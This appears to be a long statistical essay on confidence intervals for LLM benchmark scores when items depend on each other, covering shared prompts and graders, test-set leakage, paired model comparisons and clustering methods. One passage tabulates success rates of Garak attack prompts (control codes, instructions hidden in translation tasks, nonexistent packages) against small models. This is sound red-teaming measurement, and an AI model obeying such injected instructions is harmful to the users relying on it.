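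If the average were still approximately normally distributed, the U-type interval would cover the target about 88% of the time. If the scrape grew to 100,000 items and 5% of them still came from that page, the design effect would rise to about 126 and coverage would fall to about 62%. In both cases the page would account for over 90% of the variance, so the normal approximation behind these coverage figures would be questionable.

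Web scrapes could easily contain such pages, since a popular exam question or programming problem may appear on hundreds of sites. In the example with 10,000 items, deleting all but 20 of the 500 copies would reduce the design effect from 13.5 to 1.02.

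## Causes that every item shares

Some causes, which Song calls common shocks, affect every item in a benchmark, so deleting duplicates and counting sources don't help with them. An evaluator normally gives every item to the system in the same prompt format, with the same system prompt (the standing instructions), and uses one parser to extract the answers and one grader to mark them. AI agents also run in a single test harness, the software that gives them tools and carries out their actions. If any of these suits a system badly, its scores fall on all items together. Training data that contained the test set can raise the scores on all items.

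### Variance that more items do not reduce

Let $C$ stand for the shock, such as the choice of prompt format, and let $\mu(C)$ be the expected score under it. Over all the formats that an evaluator might reasonably have used, $\mu(C)$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\gamma^2$. With the format fixed, the average score varies as before, so its total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{D\sigma^2}{n} + \gamma^2.$$

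The first term shrinks as the benchmark gains items from new sources, but the second doesn't contain $n$, so it stays the same however many items there are. A shock gives every pair of items a covariance of $\gamma^2$, which adds about $n\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ to the design effect. With a shock of 3 points, this adds 4.3 for the running example's 1,000 items and about 4,300 for a million.

The table shows the consequences for the running example as templates are added. The last three columns show how often nominal 95% intervals cover $\mu$.

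| Items | Standard error without the shock (points) | With a 3-point shock (points) | Clustered coverage | Mean-type coverage | U-type coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.75 | 4.8 | 87% | 91% | 81% |
| 16,000 | 0.94 | 3.1 | 44% | 88% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 6% | 61% | 18% |

Even with perfect labels, the clustered interval does worst here in the larger benchmarks because it is the shortest. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. Messing had three AI judges score the matches under five prompts each and treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the truth. Naive intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but only 78% coverage with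 2,000.

### Song's condition on the expected score

Song allows for a common shock but assumes that

$$E[s_i] = E[s_i \mid C]$$

for every item. The expected score is then the same whatever the shock turns out to be, so $\gamma^2$ is zero. When items are drawn at random, a prompt that helps on some kinds of item and hurts equally on others satisfies this condition. A prompt that lowers the whole score violates it. Leung's condition fails in the same case: the average settles at $\mu(C)$ as the benchmark grows, so its distance from $\mu$ doesn't shrink at any rate.

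We can't test the condition with a single run because it contains only one value of $C$. A result of 700 right answers out of 1,000 could come from a system that scores 70% under every prompt, or from one that scores 75% under most prompts and 70% under this one. The two systems would produce the same pattern of scores in this run.

Without Song's condition, the mean-type and U-type intervals still apply to $\mu(C)$, the score under this prompt and this grader. This is the right target for a company that will deploy the system with exactly the tested prompt and parser, or for a competition whose rules fix the harness. Developers checking whether a new version is worse than the old one also want fixed conditions.

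It is the wrong target for a general claim about mathematical ability or for a comparison with a score from another harness. It is also too narrow for most safety claims, since people can phrase a harmful request in any way they like. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends testing reasonable changes of format before treating a safety score as independent of the test procedure. NIST's "generalized accuracy" extends a result to similar questions, but extending it to other prompts requires the additional term $\gamma^2$.

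### How far prompt formats move scores

Melanie Sclar and colleagues made the best-known early measurements by changing small details, such as spacing and separators, in prompts containing a few solved examples. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference on any task was 56 points and the median was 6.4. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) later reported shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between the examples.

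Many of the largest effects come from the parser. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the questions from seven benchmarks into five formats and gave them to four open models. The gap between a model's best and worst format, averaged over the benchmarks, ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B to 76 points for Phi-4. When the prompt asked for an answer in JSON, Phi-4 usually put a code marker in front of it, so the parser could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies to these prompts, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%.

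A more flexible grader removes much of this variation. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when it was scored by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. When another language model compared its written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The naive standard error of a 90% score on 1,000 items is 0.95 points, so the format effect would be about half the standard error with the language-model grader and about 30 times the standard error with probability scoring.

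Messing found a similarly small effect on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting these truncated replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the score's variance from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the required form of the answer. An estimate of $\gamma^2$ therefore depends heavily on which formats the evaluator considers acceptable.

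Changes to the questions themselves affect stronger models too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers and tested models including two leading ones from 2025. For each kind of change, the table gives the drop from the original score to the score on the worst variant, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 (points) | GPT-5, minimal reasoning (points) | Llama 3.1 8B (points) |
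|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These figures describe the worst variant, so they overstate the typical effect of an arbitrary format. Typos also make a question harder to read, and an evaluator wouldn't normally include them on purpose.

### How far graders move scores

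Even multiple-choice tests need a rule for replies that don't name an option. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, applied different rules to identical replies from five open models that process images and text. One benchmark they used was MMAD, which asks about defects in industrial parts and whose official scorer assigns an unclear reply to the option with the most similar spelling. When a model answered a yes-or-no question about a defect with "The object is a nail", the scorer counted this as "Yes" and marked it correct.

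Under this rule, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% on MMAD and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1%. When Hasan and Lwowski counted unclear replies as wrong, the scores fell to 44.4% and 52.2%. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores didn't change.

Neither rule was accurate. In a sample of 110 unclear replies, human readers found that the model had chosen an option in only 23%, but the official rule marked 72% correct. The stricter rule rejected the 17% of replies in which the model had given the right answer in words.

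For open-ended answers, the grader is often another language model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten such judges. Switching judges changed measured leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points, although accuracy rarely changed much. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two judges that agreed equally well with human rankings of essays but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. An upgrade within one family of judges shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

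Calling the same judge again doesn't help, since it only gives a more stable estimate of that judge's scores. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributed over 94% of the variance of a model's score to the choice of judge when a single judge marked one answer per question. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

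The choice of judge matters less when the judge can compare responses with a correct answer. Hua and colleagues repeated their ARC-Challenge analysis with a second judge, and the average accuracy of each of the seven models changed by less than one point.

### Training on the test set

A leak of test questions into the training data is a common shock only if it affects the whole test set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of a partial leak. Two models can answer only questions they saw in training, and each of 100 test questions had an independent 50% chance of being in each model's training data. One model saw 5 more of the questions than the other, so it scores 5 points higher on every run of the test. But the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so an ordinary error bar correctly shows that the lead could be due to chance.

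Suppose that one model's training data contained the entire test file and the other's contained none of it. The first model scores 100% and the second scores zero. The item scores show no variation, so any interval computed from them has zero width. A smaller leak might raise a model's score from 70% to 85%, and every subsample would then have an expected score of 85%. A leak also undermines the narrower target $\mu(C)$, because new items from the same population would not have been in the training data.

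Varying the prompt or the grader doesn't reveal such a leak. Test makers can prevent it by keeping the items secret. In an evaluation programme that NIST announced in July 2026, model developers will have no access to the test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Estimating the missing term

When the shared cause is the prompt or the grader, an evaluator can estimate $\gamma^2$ by repeating the run with different ones. Suppose the system answers the 1,000 items of the running example in five formats and scores 70%, 66%, 74%, 69% and 71%. The average is 70%, and the squared deviations from it add up to 34. The variance between formats is therefore $34/4 = 8.5$ squared points, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Differences in difficulty between templates don't contribute to this spread, because every run uses the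 same items.

Part of the spread is still chance, because the system's answers vary and some items happen to suit one format. To measure it, the evaluator subtracts each item's average and each format's average from the scores and computes the variance of the remainder. If that variance is 0.05, it adds $0.05/1000$ to the variance of each run's score, or 0.5 squared points. Subtracting this leaves an estimate of $\gamma^2 = 8.0$, or a typical format effect of 2.8 points.

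The standard error of a score from one format is then

$$\sqrt{3.75^2 + 8.0} \approx 4.7 \text{ points},$$

and the interval is plus or minus 9.2 points instead of 7.4. Averaging over the five formats divides the second term by five, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points and an interval of plus or minus 7.8. Messing uses the same kind of formula, with further terms for judges, temperature and combinations of these factors.

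An evaluator without template labels can add the format term to the variance of the mean-type interval. For a single format, this raises the half-width only from 15.9 to 16.8 points, because drawing 32 items adds much more noise than the format does.

Five formats provide only five observations of the format effect, however many items the benchmark has. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between formats runs from 1.7 to 8.4 points. The formats must also be chosen without regard to their results. With a standard deviation of 2.8 points between formats, the best of 27 would score nearly 6 points too high on average. Messing applies this reasoning to the 27 private versions of Llama 4 that its developer tried on Chatbot Arena before publishing only the best result.

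Formats can also vary within a single run. If the evaluator divides the 1,000 items at random among 50 formats, each format affects only 20 items, and the total contribution of format to the variance falls to $8.0/50$, or 0.16 squared points. This requires no additional answers from the system. The common shock becomes a set of small local ones, which Song's and Leung's methods can handle. Varying the format this way is more practical for prompts than for graders, because few evaluators could find 50 suitable graders.

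### Comparing two models on the same items

Many readers only want to know which of two models is better. If models A and B answer the same items under the same conditions, the evaluator can subtract their scores item by item:

$$\Delta_i = s_i^A - s_i^B,$$

which is 1 if only A is right, $-1$ if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. A shock that raises both models' expected scores by the same amount doesn't change the average difference, and neither does a template that is equally hard for both. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, distinguishes relative error, which can change a ranking, from absolute error, which also includes shifts common to everyone.

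The variance of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\Delta) = \frac{D_\Delta\,\sigma_\Delta^2}{n} + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu_A(C) - \mu_B(C)\big),$$

where $\sigma_\Delta^2$ and $D_\Delta$ are the variance and design effect of the differences. If the shock has variance $\gamma^2$ for each model and its effects on the two have correlation $r$, the last term is $2\gamma^2(1-r)$. It disappears only at $r = 1$. At $r = 0.5$ it equals $\gamma^2$, so the shock affects the comparison as much as it affects a single score.

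In Hasan and Lwowski's data, switching between the two scoring rules changed Pixtral's score by 21 points and Llama's by 22, but Llama's lead over Pixtral was 8.5 points under one rule and 7.8 under the other. If either model had been compared with one that always gives a clear answer letter, the difference between their scores would have shifted by the full 21 or 22 points.

Format effects often differ enough between models to change rankings. In *Brittlebench*, a single alteration changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Messing estimated that the choice of harness typically shifts models' scores by 3.5 points relative to one another. The leaderboard's published intervals separate four of 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but when Messing allowed for different items and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all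 16 pairs.

Pairing also reduces the ordinary error from the choice of items. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the variance of the paired difference is roughly $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of the models. If the two models' scores were independent, the variance would be about twice that, so their scores on the same item typically have a correlation of around 0.5.

To apply the mean-type and U-type statistics, the evaluator replaces the scores $s_i$ with the differences $\Delta_i$ and tests whether their mean is zero. The evaluator should draw the same items for both models. Suppose that in the running example A alone is right on 135 items and B alone on 85, so A leads by 70% to 65%. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.466. If both models do badly on mostly the same templates, the intraclass correlation of the differences might be 0.05 instead of 0.3, which gives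 a design effect of about 2.

| Interval for A's lead of 5 points | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|
| Naive, without pairing | 4.1 |
| Naive, paired | 2.9 |
| Clustered by template, paired | 4.0 |
| U-type, paired, 3,969 pairs of items | 7.5 (typical) |
| Mean-type, paired, 32 items | 16.1 |

Pairing makes the two resampling intervals more reliable, and both cover the true difference about 94% of the time at a design effect of 2. They are no shorter than the intervals for a single score. The clustered interval excludes zero, but the U-type test rejects equality in only about 16% of draws and the mean-type test in about 9%.

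Averaging several answers per item would narrow both resampling intervals. On MATH-500, Wang found that the choice of questions typically caused less than half as much error in a difference as random variation in the answers did. Averaging away most of the error from the answers would reduce $\sigma_\Delta$ and the width of both intervals by more than half.

The evaluator should also estimate the format effect on the difference between two models' scores. Suppose model B scores 65%, 62%, 68%, 65% and 65% in the five formats used for A. A's lead is then 5, 4, 6, 4 and 6 points, with a variance of 1.0 squared point. If chance contributes 0.5 squared points for each model, it accounts for all of this variance, so the estimated format effect on the lead is zero. Five formats are too few to establish that the true effect is zero, but in this example most of the 2.8-point effect on A's score cancels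 when B's score is subtracted.

### Contrasts within one benchmark

A result by Lin and colleagues might appear to guarantee such cancellation. They assume that a model's item scores are exchangeable, which means that reordering the items doesn't change their joint distribution, and that the sequence could continue without end. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the scores then behave like independent draws once we know a hidden factor $\Theta$, which plays the role of a common shock. For any weights $a_i$,

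$$E\Big[\sum_i a_i s_i \,\Big|\, \Theta\Big] = \Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\,\mu(\Theta).$$

The hidden factor cancels out of a weighted sum of item scores if the weights add up to zero, as they do in the difference between a random subset's average and the full average, or between the averages of two random halves of a benchmark. When $\mu(\Theta)$ varies, the factor cancels only for such weights, so it remains in the average score, whose weights add up to one.

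With 95% confidence, the score on a random 5,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions is therefore within 1.54 points of the score on all of them, whatever the hidden factor is. For six models that Lin and colleagues tested, 95% of the actual errors were below 1.11 points.

The result also requires every item to have the same expected score once $\Theta$ is known. A prompt that lowers a model's arithmetic scores more than its history scores changes the difference between them, even though the weights in that difference add up to zero.

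Comparing models A and B involves two hidden factors, $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$. The weights on the two models' scores add up to zero, but the scores don't form a single exchangeable sequence. Given these factors, the expected difference is $\mu(\Theta_A) - \mu(\Theta_B)$. The shock cancels from this difference only if it moves both models' scores equally, and exchangeability within each model's scores doesn't imply that it does.

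Lin and colleagues do extend their method to paired comparisons, but they use it to ask how closely a random subset reproduces one model's lead on the full benchmark. They treat the differences between the two models' item scores as one sequence. Because a difference can range from $-1$ to 1, the guarantee for 5,000 MMLU questions widens to 3.1 points. If model A had trained on the whole test set, the subset would reproduce A's inflated lead just as accurately.

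## Finding the clusters or bounding the dependence

Song's and Leung's intervals use only the scores and the assumption that dependence is local. Most evaluators also have the text of the items, can often get other AI systems' answers to the same items, and may be able to say how many items could plausibly share a source. The table shows what each kind of information offers in the running example, where an evaluator who knows the templates would report plus or minus 7.4 points.

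| Information | Method | Main assumption | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item texts | Group similar items and cluster the standard error | Dependent items have similar texts | 7.4 with the right groups, 2.8 with unrelated ones |
| Other systems' answers | Group items that the same systems unexpectedly pass or fail | The systems are not close relatives | As above |
| A rough division into eight large groups | t-test on the group averages | The groups are nearly independent | About 9 |
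| No item depends on more than 19 others | Multiply the naive variance by 20 | The limit is right and the average is nearly normal | 12.7 |
| The same limit | Janson's inequality | The limit is right | 19.2 |

### Grouping items by their text

Llewellyn and colleagues measured how clumped the embeddings are in 15 sets of test prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They used the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tight clumps. It was above 0.6 in every set and highest, at 0.90, for MMLU's world history questions, many of which quote a historical document. Real texts never fill the space of possible embeddings evenly, so a value above 0.5 doesn't show that items share sources or that their scores depend on each other.

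Llewellyn and colleagues also built a Bayesian model that uses the scores as well as the texts. It repeats four steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw a number of clusters $S$ at random, typically around half the number of prompts.
2. Divide the prompts into $S$ clusters with similar embeddings.
3. Assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, and draw a plausible value for it given their pooled results.
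4. Average the success rates of the $S$ clusters, counting each cluster equally.

The model gives more weight to repetitions whose clusters explain the scores well. The weighted averages provide an estimate and an interval without requiring us to know the number of clusters in advance.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the model on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models. Two small language models answered every prompt 25 times. The table gives the attacks' success rates against one of them, Mamba-2.8B, with intervals in brackets.

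| Goal of the attack | Prompts | Naive | Clusters from text | Clusters labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce control codes that disrupt other software | 58 | 31% (22–40) | 26% (24–28) | 20% (20–20) |
| Drift into other text while repeating a word forever | 36 | 59% (54–65) | 58% (56–60) | 59% (58–59) |
| Obey an instruction hidden in a translation task | 64 | 41% (36–46) | 43% (39–46) | 46% (45–46) |
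| Write code that uses non-existent packages | 64 | 4% (2–6) | 5% (4–5) | 5% (4–6) |

A correction for positive dependence normally makes an interval wider, but in the first row it makes the interval less than a quarter as wide. The reason is that the two intervals have different targets. The naive interval allows for the choice of prompts. If it is a 95% interval, its half-width of 9 points implies that the success rates of the 58 prompts had a standard deviation of about 35 points. The Bayesian interval treats the clusters it found as the whole target. For a given set of clusters, its variance is

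$$\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{25\,n_k+3},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of prompts in cluster $k$ and $\hat p_k$ is the estimated success rate. This variance comes only from chance in the answers. With enough answers per prompt it would shrink to zero, even if there were only three clusters. The clustering itself isn't what makes the interval narrow. When Llewellyn and colleagues put every prompt in its own cluster, the interval was 31% to 32%.

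A reader who wants to generalize to attacks of this kind needs a second term, the between-cluster variance of the success rates, divided by $S$. Suppose the 58 prompts formed ten clusters whose success rates had a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error for new clusters would be $35/\sqrt{10}$, or 11 points, and the 95% interval would be about plus or minus 25 points.

Counting clusters equally also changes the estimate. If 40 near-copies of one prompt succeed half the time and 18 unrelated prompts never succeed, the average over prompts is 34%, but the average over the 19 clusters is about 3%. In the first set of attacks, Mamba is 10 points more vulnerable than Pythia-2.8B by the naive averages. Clustering by text reduces the difference to 2 points, and clustering by the human labels reverses it, with 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia. Either average can be right, depending on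 whether the evaluator cares about prompts or kinds of attack.

Llewellyn and colleagues report that their model reduced the average error in predicting results for held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. However, they divided the prompts so that each part contained a similar mix of the human-labelled clusters. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts new prompts from familiar clusters, and gives little evidence about new clusters. The model also starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely, which can bias the estimate when clusters are small. When every prompt was in its own cluster, the model estimated a success rate of 7% for the last set of attacks, with an interval of 6% to 9%, although only 4% had succeeded.

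An evaluator interested in the wider target can instead use the text clusters to compute the ordinary clustered standard error, which accounts only for dependence within clusters. Ailem and colleagues found that ANLI items with similar wording did not tend to have similar results, which suggests that clusters based on text alone will miss some of the dependence.

### Learned clusters with a stricter test

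Mistakes in the grouping matter less when the groups are large, because fewer pairs of related items end up in different groups. Cao, Hansen and colleagues (2018), in *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters*, developed this approach for data where the analyst knows how far apart observations are but has no natural groups. Their method has three stages:

1. For each number of clusters from two up to a small maximum, such as eight, divide the observations into clusters of near neighbours.
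2. Fit a simple model in which correlation fades with distance, and simulate data from it. For each number of clusters and each possible $p$-value threshold up to 5%, record how often the test rejects a true hypothesis and how often it rejects false ones. Among the combinations that reject the true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, choose the one with the most power.
3. Apply the chosen test to the real data.

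Because the clusters are few and large and the threshold can never exceed 5%, the only harm from a wrong simulation model in large samples is lost power. This guarantee covers the two few-group tests described below, but not clustered standard errors, which need stronger assumptions when there are few groups.

Cao and colleagues applied the method to a study of whether insurgent attacks reduced voter turnout in 205 Afghan districts. The 95% interval excluded zero when they clustered by district, but included zero under every method that allowed for dependence between neighbouring districts. Under the fitted model, a test clustered by district would have to reject only at $p$-values below 0.006 to keep its false rejection rate at 5%.

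For a benchmark, the distance between embeddings could replace geographical distance. If clustering sorted the running example's 50 templates into eight groups without splitting any, a t-test on the group averages would give an interval of about ±9 points, slightly wider than the ±7.4 points from perfect labels. If the groups were unrelated to the templates, the interval would be about ±3.4 points, which is much too narrow.

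The theory also requires the observations to be spread fairly evenly. A web scrape with hundreds of copies of one page violates this condition. In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, many items may lie close to the boundary between two clusters, which makes related items more likely to fall into different clusters.

### Grouping items by how systems answer them

A single system's scores don't show which items belong together. Running the same system again doesn't help, because the repeated answers differ only by chance. But if many different systems have taken the test, those that do unexpectedly well on one item should also do unexpectedly well on another item from the same source.

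Educational testers have long looked for such patterns with item response theory, which predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. One common version gives system $\ell$, with ability $\theta_\ell$, the following chance of passing item $i$:

$$p_i(\theta_\ell) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_\ell-b_i)}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, $a_i$ measures how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones, and $c_i$ is the success rate of very weak systems. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. In 1984 Wendy Yen proposed the statistic $Q_3$, the correlation between two items' residuals across all test-takers. If ability and difficulty explain everything the items have in common, $Q_3$ is close to zero.

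*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) computes $Q_3$ for five benchmarks, using 3,467 to 4,680 language models for each. The second column below gives the average $Q_3$ over all pairs of items, and the last two give the share of pairs whose adjusted $Q_3$ is above each of two common thresholds.

| Benchmark | Average $Q_3$ | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
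| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence, the absence of such leftover correlation, holds reasonably well, and they attribute the exceptions to shared templates or topics. But correlation in even 1% or 2% of pairs can substantially increase the standard error. In the running example, the 1.9% of pairs that share a template make the variance 6.7 times as large. In TruthfulQA, 2.1% of pairs means that each of the 627 items is related to about 13 others on average.

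Some of these exceptions may come from similarity between models rather than dependence between items. With $L$ unrelated models, $Q_3$ for two unrelated items has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt L$. With 3,500 models this is 0.017, so almost no unrelated pair would exceed 0.20. But public leaderboards contain many variants of the same few base models, and variants tend to make the same mistakes. If the models carried only as much information as about 135 unrelated ones, chance alone would put 1% of item pairs above 0.20 and about 0.02% above 0.30. The observed share above 0.30 for HellaSwag and ARC is ten times that, so some of the item pairs probably are related.

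Similarity between models can also make unrelated items look linked. If one family of models trained on a leaked file of 200 test items, its members will all do unexpectedly well on those items, even if the items come from different sources. An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping only one model from each family, or by accepting a link between two items only if it appears in two separate sets of families.

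If the prediction leaves out part of what makes systems good or bad, unrelated items will have correlated residuals. In an extreme case, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adjusted only for model size. The average correlation between subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests, fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) applied $Q_3$ to students' course results. In simulated data with two kinds of ability, about 46 of 190 course pairs exceeded the threshold even under a model that allowed for more than one ability.

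**The threshold.** *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which studies the criteria used to grade AI answers, sets the threshold by simulation. It generates data with no leftover dependence, analyses them in the same way as the real data, and takes the value that 5% of simulated pairs exceed. It also leaves the two criteria under test out of the ability estimate. A 5% threshold works for describing a data set but is far too lenient for finding groups. A benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so about 25,000 would exceed the threshold by chance, whereas only 9,500 pairs in the running example share a template.

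An analyst can compare the similarity of item texts with the correlation of their residuals, using each as a check on the other. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) used a language model to rate how much incidental content the items of an educational test share, and compared the ratings with the residual correlations. A pair of items with both similar wording and correlated residuals is a stronger candidate for a shared source than a pair with only one of these.

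### From linked pairs to groups

Yong Cai (2022), in *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters*, uses correlations between pairs of units to find clusters in panel data, which are repeated observations of the same units, such as firms or regions, over many periods. Cai estimates the correlation between every two units over time and sets the small ones to zero. Units that are still linked by the remaining correlations, directly or through other units, form a cluster. Cai proves that if every nonzero correlation exceeds some fixed minimum, the probability of finding the true clusters approaches one as the number of periods grows.

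For a benchmark, the units would be items and the periods would be AI systems. Linking is risky because one false link merges two groups. In the running example, 490,000 pairs of items come from different templates. To expect less than one false link among them, an evaluator with $L$ unrelated systems needs a threshold of about $4.6/\sqrt L$. Finding residual correlations of 0.3 then takes roughly 235 such systems, and correlations of 0.1 take about 2,100. Cai's proof allows neighbouring periods to be related if the relation fades quickly over time. AI systems have no such order, so the proof doesn't cover families of similar models.

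In Cai's simulations, the method found far too many clusters when there were too few periods. With 200 units in 25 clusters and 100 periods, it found 198 clusters on average, putting almost every unit in a group of its own. A test at the 10% level, using standard errors clustered by these groups, rejected the true value 44% of the time. With 200 periods, the method found 36 clusters and the test rejected the true value 13% of the time, close to the 12% rate with the true clusters.

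Cai also describes an earlier method by Bai and colleagues that adds up only the estimated covariances that exceed a threshold, without forming groups. This would suit chains of partly copied web pages, which linking would merge into one large group. In Cai's simulations, the earlier method's test at the 10% level rejected the true value at most 1% of the time and had less power than Cai's own method.

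Once an evaluator has found groups of items, a testlet model can measure how strongly the groups affect the answers. A testlet is a set of questions that share a passage or other material. The model starts with system $\ell$'s ability minus item $i$'s difficulty, $\theta_\ell - b_i$, and adds a term $\gamma_{\ell c}$ for how well the system handles testlet $c$ in particular, giving $\theta_\ell - b_i + \gamma_{\ell c}$. If the variance of $\gamma$ is zero, the testlet has no effect beyond ability and difficulty.

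$Q_3$ and the variance of $\gamma$ both leave out difficulty that all systems share, so neither can replace the intraclass correlation in the design effect. Suppose every system passes 95% of the items from one template and 20% of those from another, with no further template effects. $Q_3$ is then zero for every pair, although the choice of templates strongly affects each system's score. The evaluator should use other systems' answers only to find the groups, and then apply the clustered formula to the scores of the system under test. This method will miss templates that differ only in shared difficulty. That matters less when comparing two systems, because shared difficulty mostly cancels in the difference.

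### Intervals from a few groups

Grouping items by text or by behaviour may yield only a few groups that an evaluator can trust to be independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), tested several intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known clusters. They drew a system's overall success rate $\theta$ at random between 0 and 1. Each cluster then got its own success rate from a distribution with mean $\theta$, and a parameter $d$ controlled how much the clusters differed. The intraclass correlation is $1/(1+d)$, which averages about 0.6 over the values of $d$ they used.

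Neither the naive nor the clustered interval reached its nominal coverage on these small benchmarks, and only a Bayesian interval based on the clustered model did so at every size. To compute it, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$, weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of right answers in every cluster, and take the range of $\theta$ that contains the middle 95% of the weight. Unlike the model of Llewellyn and colleagues, this one estimates the success rate over all possible clusters, so its interval stays wide when there are few clusters, even if each contains many answers.

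The comparison favours the Bayesian interval because the data came from the model that the interval is based on. Any Bayesian interval has the right average coverage under those conditions. Bowyer and colleagues got similar results with other distributions for $\theta$ and with fixed values of it, but the clusters always varied in the way the model specifies.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, but econometricians have two. The first, by Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller, treats the average of each group as a single observation and applies an ordinary t-test. With $q$ groups whose averages have mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $s_g$, the 95% interval is

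$$\bar g \pm t_{q-1}\,\frac{s_g}{\sqrt q},$$

where $t_{q-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with $q-1$ degrees of freedom. It is 2.57 for six groups and 2.06 for 26. The items within a group may depend on each other in any way, as long as the group averages are nearly normal and independent.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items from each of six documents, and a system scores 62%, 67%, 70%, 71%, 75% and 81% on the six sets of items. These scores have a mean of 71% and a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the interval is 71% plus or minus 6.9 points. The usual clustered formula gives plus or minus 4.8 points, and the naive formula gives plus or minus 3.6.

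The second method is a randomisation test, which Cao and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Ivan Canay and colleagues. It assumes symmetry instead of normality, so if the true mean is $\mu$, each group average is as likely to be a given distance above $\mu$ as below it. The analyst subtracts $\mu$ from the group averages, reverses their signs in all $2^q$ combinations, and computes the t-statistic for each. The test rejects $\mu$ if the actual statistic is among the largest 5% in absolute value.

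Reversing all the signs at once doesn't change the size of the statistic, so the smallest possible $p$-value is $2/2^q$. With five groups this is 6.25%, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. With six groups it is 3.1%, and the test rejects only when all six averages lie on the same side of $\mu$. The interval then runs from the lowest group average to the highest, which is 62% to 81% in the example.

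Both methods give each group equal weight, so they suit groups of similar size. On SWE-bench Verified, a repository with a few tasks would count as much as Django, which has 231.

### Limits on the number of dependent items

An evaluator who can't find the groups may still be able to limit their size. Suppose that no item depends on more than $k$ others. Two items with standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ have a covariance of at most $\sigma_i\sigma_j$, which is never more than $(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)/2$. In the sum of covariances over ordered pairs, each item appears at most $k$ times in first place and $k$ times in second place, so its variance enters at most $k$ times in total:

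$$\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,s_j) \le k\sum_i\sigma_i^2, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D \le 1+k.$$

The limit is exact when the items come in groups of $k+1$ that always stand or fall together.

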